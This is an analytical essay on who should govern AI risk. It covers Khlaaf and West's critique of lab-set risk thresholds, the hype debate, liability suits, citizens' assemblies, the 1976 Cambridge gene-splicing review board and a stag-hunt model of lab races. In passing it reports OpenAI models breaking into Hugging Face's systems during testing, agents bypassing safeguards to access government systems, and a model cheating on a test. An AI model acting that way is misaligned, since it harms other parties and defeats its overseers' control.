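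Khlaaf had developed this point with Sarah Myers West in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The paper starts from the risk threshold, which is the amount of risk that a person or society is willing to bear. No complex system is free of risk, so nobody can call one safe without such a threshold. Aviation regulators, for example, want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's workplace safety regulator generally treats an industrial hazard as intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year.

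These figures matter less than who sets them and who has to prove they are met. In such industries a public body decides how much risk is tolerable. The developer specifies what the system is for, works out how it could fail, and provides evidence that the risk is below the limit. The regulator can refuse approval if the evidence is poor.

AI has no agreed thresholds of this kind. Khlaaf and West argue that AI labs and organisations focused on AI safety have set their own risk tolerances instead, and so have taken over life-or-death decisions that belong to democratic processes. The method, which they call "safety revisionism", is to replace the established techniques and vocabulary of safety engineering with vaguer ones. They think this speeds up military adoption of AI and lowers the standards of safety and security it has to meet. They expect a race to the bottom that would harm the United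 States' own security, since its forces would depend on unreliable systems.

They blame a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks for skewing these tolerances. The idea of an arms race could plausibly do this, because a military system that often fails may look acceptable if the alternative is losing to China. On the day of the accord, Trump presented AI as such a race, with no "second place". Two weeks earlier, Krasodomski had warned against using Anthropic's alarm to escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

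The critics' charge against concern about existential risk is weaker, because people who fear extinction usually want more caution. Their fear leads to lower standards only when they also believe that a careful lab must build powerful AI before less careful ones do. Some people at the labs believe this, but many AI safety researchers reject it.

The breach is a good example of the problem that Khlaaf and West describe. OpenAI's safety policy promises that if a model reaches the top tier of risk, called "critical", the company will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face episode might have crossed that line, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, whereas an aircraft maker needs a regulator to approve its aeroplane as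 airworthy.

One could object that the older methods don't fit. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because they know what the valve is for and have data on many valves. They have no comparable data on a new general-purpose model that can write software, give medical advice and operate a computer. But this lack of data supports Khlaaf and West's case as much as it weakens it, because a developer in a safety-critical industry can't use a system without showing that it is safe enough. They want the same rule for the models behind AI products when those models are used in weapons or other critical systems.

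A harder problem is that certification usually applies to systems in use. The more capable of the two models in the July breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Checks on finished products would have missed it, so AI would also need rules for experiments, like those for research reactors or laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation, including controls on training, internal use and containment. The first gap is the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks, which is close to Khlaaf and West's starting point.

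### Is the danger hype?

In May, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). By the end of the summer, there was a lot of evidence for those claims. OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone at OpenAI intending it. AI agents had also accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra brought major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Research published by Anthropic in June found that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase.

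So the hype claim is wrong if it means that these systems are too weak to do much harm by themselves. But the events of 2026 don't establish that AI threatens human extinction. No incident came close to killing everyone, and a model that cheats on a test is far from one that takes over the world. Khlaaf's version of the claim, which accepts real safety problems but calls predictions of extinction unsubstantiated, is still defensible.

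Gebru's description of AI systems holds up better than her conclusion. She wants people to talk about "faulty, unreliable systems" instead of superintelligent ones, and a system that breaks into another company during a test is certainly faulty. An AI safety researcher would call it misaligned, which means much the same thing. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens when a faulty system becomes more capable. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of such incidents would only grow as the models improve. If he is right, people have no reason to fear these systems less because they are called faulty.

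Much of the critics' case doesn't depend on the answer. These parts do need AI to be fairly weak:

- the view that warnings of catastrophe are mainly advertising, since an accurate warning is useful to the public even when it also sells products;
- the view that attention to future danger is wasted, which was always hard to defend unless the danger was remote.

The case for liability doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a person whose computer is broken into suffers the same loss whether the AI responsible was highly capable or malfunctioning. The complaints about who sets risk thresholds and about money get stronger as the systems get more powerful. In *Timnit Gebru*, a June interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that its incentives need to be separated from companies and the military. She also complained of missing documentation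 and of researchers who test models on their training data, a flaw that matters more if the models are dangerous.

### Can the labs govern themselves?

The evidence on self-governance supports the critics much more clearly. According to the *New York Times* report that Duball summarises, OpenAI executives called for faster model testing in the same months that the company was ignoring its staff's warnings, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

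In October, Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that labs often run models internally without having deployed their safeguards. Both are research fellows who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders see the version that the company sells, with its filters and monitoring in place, and have little way to check what happens before its release.

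The strongest evidence against the critics is that OpenAI did pause. Pausing costs money, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a cheaper way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also seemed aware of the critics' objection. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes him saying on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development in a way that "does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone" and doesn't feel like collusion among the labs. But OpenAI decided when to pause and what the pause covered, and the public had to hope that it would make the same choice when more money was at stake.

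The companies were under some outside control in 2026. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and government officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They show that the US government could compel a lab when it wanted to, which suggests that it chose to let the September accord be voluntary.

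It is less clear that the companies' warnings led to that choice, as Gebru's account of regulatory capture requires. The lab employees had asked for an international effort to make a verified slowdown possible. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". The accord is what the critics predicted, but Trump may have signed it simply because he opposed regulation, whatever the companies wanted.

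A class action is now testing Gebru's preferred remedy, which is to hold companies liable under existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach. They rely on California's law against computer intrusion and argue, as Ringer does, that the models' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from its chatbots.

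Courts can hold AI companies liable before anyone settles the argument about superintelligence, but they usually act only after the harm is done. A court can make OpenAI pay for a break-in, and that prospect may make it more careful. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent against the worst outcomes. This is the best argument for adding rules that apply before release.

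### Safety advocates who don't trust the labs either

Many people who fear advanced AI want such rules. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They feared that much of the country's digital infrastructure would be at risk if researchers couldn't keep their models under control. These legislators take the danger as seriously as Amodei does, but they have responded with legislation.

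David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit called Evitable, was blunter. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he told Democracy Now!, which also interviewed Gebru. He has also called it "insane" to let AI systems take over designing their successors unless they are clearly aligned. Krueger and Gebru disagree about whether AI could end humanity. But if Krueger is right and a regulator made developers prove their systems safe, as Khlaaf and West want, the most advanced models would be kept out of critical uses.

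The fight over SB 1047 had already set safety advocates against most of the leading labs, which makes it harder to group the two together, as Khlaaf and West often do. Even Chan and Manning, who know the labs well, said publicly that the labs can't be fully trusted. Criticism of a company for judging its own safety doesn't apply to a researcher who wants someone else to judge the company.

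## Who should decide instead, and how would it work?

The AI ethics scholars want the communities affected by AI to have power over it, and they give three reasons.

One reason to include the people AI affects is fairness. Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether anyone may impose it on them. Someone who lives near a data centre may pay more for electricity because of it, and a gig worker can lose income when an app changes, though neither agreed to this.

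Another reason is that people who live with a system notice failures its developers miss. In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), the New York socialists of the DSA Tech Action Working Group encouraged people to testify at a city council hearing on AI in October. The group told them "You don't need to be an AI expert" to describe harm in their own lives, and suggested topics such as facial recognition and electricity bills.

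The scholars also point out that AI developers have a stake in how AI is regulated. In 2023, Sarah Myers West of AI Now noted that OpenAI had asked for regulation of AGI, or of models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling (AI Now Institute, *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*). According to Democracy Without Borders, the same worry led the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to propose a citizens' assembly for OpenAI that would join or replace its appointed board members.

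These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Developers' conflict of interest is a reason to stop them from judging their own products, but an independent regulator would also solve that problem. Local knowledge is a reason to consult affected communities, but decision-makers can learn from them without giving them a vote. Only the fairness argument supports giving these communities the power to decide.

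The fairness argument also covers more people than the scholars usually apply it to. In their 2023 reply to FLI, the scholars who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" named particular groups, such as migrants and gig workers. But extinction risk affects everyone, so everyone would have a claim to a say. A sensible version of the principle gives people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. Job applicants would then have a special claim to a say over hiring software, while the public as a whole would decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

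The scholars also ask for different amounts of power:

- a voice, meaning that officials or companies consult people before they decide;
- a power to refuse, meaning that people can stop a system or a building;
- enforceable law, which elected bodies make and companies must obey.

### Law that puts the burden on companies

The most detailed proposal, the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), is mainly about law. AI Now wrote it with two American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The framework rests on three principles.

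The groups want officials to start by enforcing existing laws against discrimination, deception and monopoly. They also want simple, easily enforced bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring and firing. Another ban would stop the dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI businesses. The burden of proof would move from regulators and injured people to companies, which would have to prove at each stage of a system's life that it is not harmful.

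Their model is drug regulation. An American drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a drug on people. It then runs three phases of trials, and only about one in ten drugs that enter them wins approval. The groups want AI companies to test and document their systems before release, publish a version of the documents, and then undergo yearly assessments by outside auditors with full access to the data. They do not ask for an "FDA for AI", and they expect AI rules to be faster and more flexible than drug rules.

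The groups were right to worry about weak audits. They warned in 2023 that audits by a company's own staff, or by contractors it hires, tend to strengthen the largest companies. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on both kinds of audit.

The burden of proof is harder to apply than it sounds, because somebody still has to set the kind of risk threshold that Khlaaf and West describe. Under the framework, mostly lawmakers and regulators would set it. Affected people would get explanations, a way to complain and a public database, but no vote. A national ban on predictive policing would apply even in a neighbourhood whose residents wanted predictive policing. Zero Trust makes a good case for law, but it does little to put affected communities in charge.

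In July 2025, just before the White House released its AI plan, more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan, which AI Now helped organise. The organisations included unions, environmental justice groups and consumer groups. According to the AI Now Institute, its leaders Myers West and Amba Kak said the White House plan served companies that want AI "used on us, not by us".

Nobody elected AI Now, and the 90 organisations chose themselves. Unions have a better claim to speak for others, since their members can vote the leaders out, but many data workers have no union. The lack of a mandate would be a serious objection if the coalition wanted to make the rules itself, but it matters less because the coalition is asking lawmakers to act, and advocates don't need a mandate to do that.

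### A voice that nobody has to heed

On 19 October 2026, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York. The speakers included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan, and the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao, according to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein describes the resistance to AI as resistance to the "oligarch power" of tech companies.

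Despite its name, the event was closer to a rally than to an assembly that deliberates and votes, but it could still put pressure on people with power. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* that the actress Ilana Glazer asked Mamdani on stage whether he would push Governor Kathy Hochul to sign a bill restricting new data centres, and he said yes. Hochul had already imposed a narrower moratorium by executive order, the first in any state.

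Consultation can also be just for show. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training data or answer a company's survey take part in building a system, but they don't necessarily gain any control over it.

The labs' own experiments suggest the warning was right. Landemore recalls in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write principles for a model. The resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams in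 2023 to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore advised that programme and thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

Both companies may have been sincere, but nobody could make them continue. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for judging how democratic such processes are. A quick check is whether the company must do anything differently if the public says no, and neither company had to.

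### Saying no to a data centre

American voters had more power than that over data centres, which the DSA Tech Action Working Group blames for higher electricity bills and climate damage. They voted data centres down in the November 2026 midterms, according to an election roundtable that the AI Now Institute lists in its press coverage.

This is the clearest case of affected communities deciding something about AI. The voters were judging what a large building would do to their town, so they didn't need to understand language models. Voting also settles who speaks for a community, at least where the community is a town with an electoral roll.

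But a town can block only projects within its own borders. A company can build in another town instead, perhaps a poorer one that needs the tax revenue, and train the same model on the same data. The voters had no say over what the model does, and the workers who label its data may live on another continent. A statewide rule like New York's is harder to avoid, so communities have reason to want legislation as well as local votes.

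In Gebru's favourite example, a community builds its own technology. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, works on a small budget to make tools for reviving the Māori language. It also built its own computing cluster, a kind of small data centre, to avoid renting from Google or Amazon. Gebru told Satyanarayana that DAIR has tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices.

Te Hiku is good evidence that useful AI doesn't require a giant company, and because it is independent, no cloud provider can dictate terms to it. But it doesn't give Māori speakers any control over OpenAI. A community that runs its own speech tools can still be harmed by somebody else's surveillance system, or by a cyberattack from somebody else's model.

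### The citizens who judged gene-splicing

In 1976, the year after the Asilomar meeting, the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a decision more like the one about advanced AI. Harvard planned a special laboratory for gene-splicing, and the city council held two hearings before overflow audiences. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also voted to establish an Experimentation Review Board.

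Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this, fearing that it would set the members against each other. The members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. Cambridge Day reports that none had done biological research, although one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. They had to judge whether the proposed P3 experiments could harm public health in the city, and to review the containment methods in the new federal guidelines.

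The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December it agreed that the work could go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the federal guidelines and some extra conditions. The biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson took opposite sides in the dispute, but both praised the board. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that it had done a "highly successful job educating itself".

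The city then adopted rules that went further than the federal ones. Committees overseeing the research had to include representatives of the laboratory technicians, and workers had to receive safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. In *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, Dahl (1977) describes how three members of the first citizens' group advised a second, which the council had authorised to oversee the research. Even with these rules, Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

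The board is strong evidence that people who aren't experts can make such decisions. Its members had to listen to experts who disagreed and decide whether the precautions were good enough for their city, but they didn't have to design an experiment. The extra protection for technicians is also the kind of result that AI ethics scholars hope for, since technicians would have been among the first to get hurt.

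The board's backing from an elected council was important. The council first stopped the riskier work, which gave ordinary people time to learn, and it could turn their advice into law. The AI labs' consultations included neither a halt to riskier work nor a way to turn advice into law.

A board like Cambridge's would find AI harder to govern in some ways. The Cambridge board could start from published science and federal guidelines, whereas much of what an AI board would need to know is secret. Cambridge Day also argues that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, although the existing data supported them too. AI companies can afford to polish their arguments a great deal. A lay board may also approve the work it reviews, as Cambridge's did, so scholars who favour public control can't assume that it will produce the restrictions they want.

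### An assembly for the whole world

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI for everybody. Its members would represent the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of the labs and national governments.

Landemore has long favoured choosing such members by lot and having them debate before they decide. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) sketches one global version of this, in which people drawn by lot from many countries form an independent core assembly and local communities organise their own assemblies around it.

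Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the incentives that labs and governments face. They think the race between labs is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma Axios described, in which each lab does better by racing whatever its rivals do. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag and goes after a hare only for fear that the others will do so first.

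Some invented numbers make the difference clear. The table gives the value of each outcome to one lab.

| The lab's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. In the stag hunt, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so the lab does better by slowing down whenever *p* is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* even if the rival is certain to slow down. So assuring the lab that its rival will slow down can stop the race in a stag hunt, but stopping it in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, such as by adding a penalty.

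Landemore and Tang think reassurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the labs bring in the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so rival labs have little reason to trust the results, and rival governments have even less. Both would be more likely to believe an assembly that no lab or government controls.

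The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead. That holds for a government that thinks racing might ruin everyone, but not for one that agrees with President Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Scholars who dismiss extinction as hype would also have trouble using this argument, since it relies on fear of a common disaster.

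The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an assembly of 100 that represented humanity would also have only about four Americans. This is fair, but it gives the US government an easy excuse to ignore the assembly's conclusions.

The independence is new since the August essay, in which Landemore wanted to begin with a mass consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, because no government could reach so many people so quickly. Online discussions would follow, then national assemblies and a global one that could amend the result. Landemore conceded that a few labs would control the models and that the models' values can be narrower than humanity's. The resulting "constitution" would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which Landemore admits many signatories violate daily.

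The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the focus on temporary assemblies and argues that researchers should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This correction is useful for data workers because a union can return the next year to challenge a company that breaks its promise, when an assembly would already have disbanded.

### Speed and secrets

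Even supporters of democratic control worry that it is too slow. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The Cambridge board reported five months after the council's vote, and a new AI model could go out of date in that time.

The best reply is to have citizens set limits in advance. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, suggests that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do in an emergency and later review whether they acted legitimately. Randomly chosen citizens would not have to decide overnight whether to shut down a model.

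The same division of labour helps with the problems of expertise and secrecy. Citizens can decide what chance of a mass-casualty accident they would accept without seeing a lab's code. Evaluators with access to the code could then judge whether a model was within that limit. This is close to what Khlaaf and West want. But the citizens would have to trust much of what the evaluators told them, so the evaluators' funding would matter as much as the assembly's membership.

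### What if the public wants a pause?

In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place.

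These numbers are awkward for anyone who expects public control to move attention away from catastrophic risk. FLI asked for a pause in 2023, and most of the public now seems to agree. But the polls don't show that people want it for FLI's reasons. Someone who wants to pause both AI development and data-centre construction may fear extinction, a higher electricity bill or the loss of a job. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of what people think of different proposals. An assembly could at least ask its members to explain their reasons.

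The public's mixed motives have made some broad alliances possible. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, several religious groups and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, alongside FLI, Pause AI and David Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who ran Mamdani's campaign and now works on AI regulation, tells safety advocates that they are in the same kind of fight against corporate power that labour and the populist left have always waged. themayadecline argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk would also cut the AI companies' profits, so the companies will resist it.

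That is a good reason to campaign together, but the allies would still have to choose what to ask for first. A pause in training new models would not help someone just rejected for a job by an existing program, and a ban on automated hiring would not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face.
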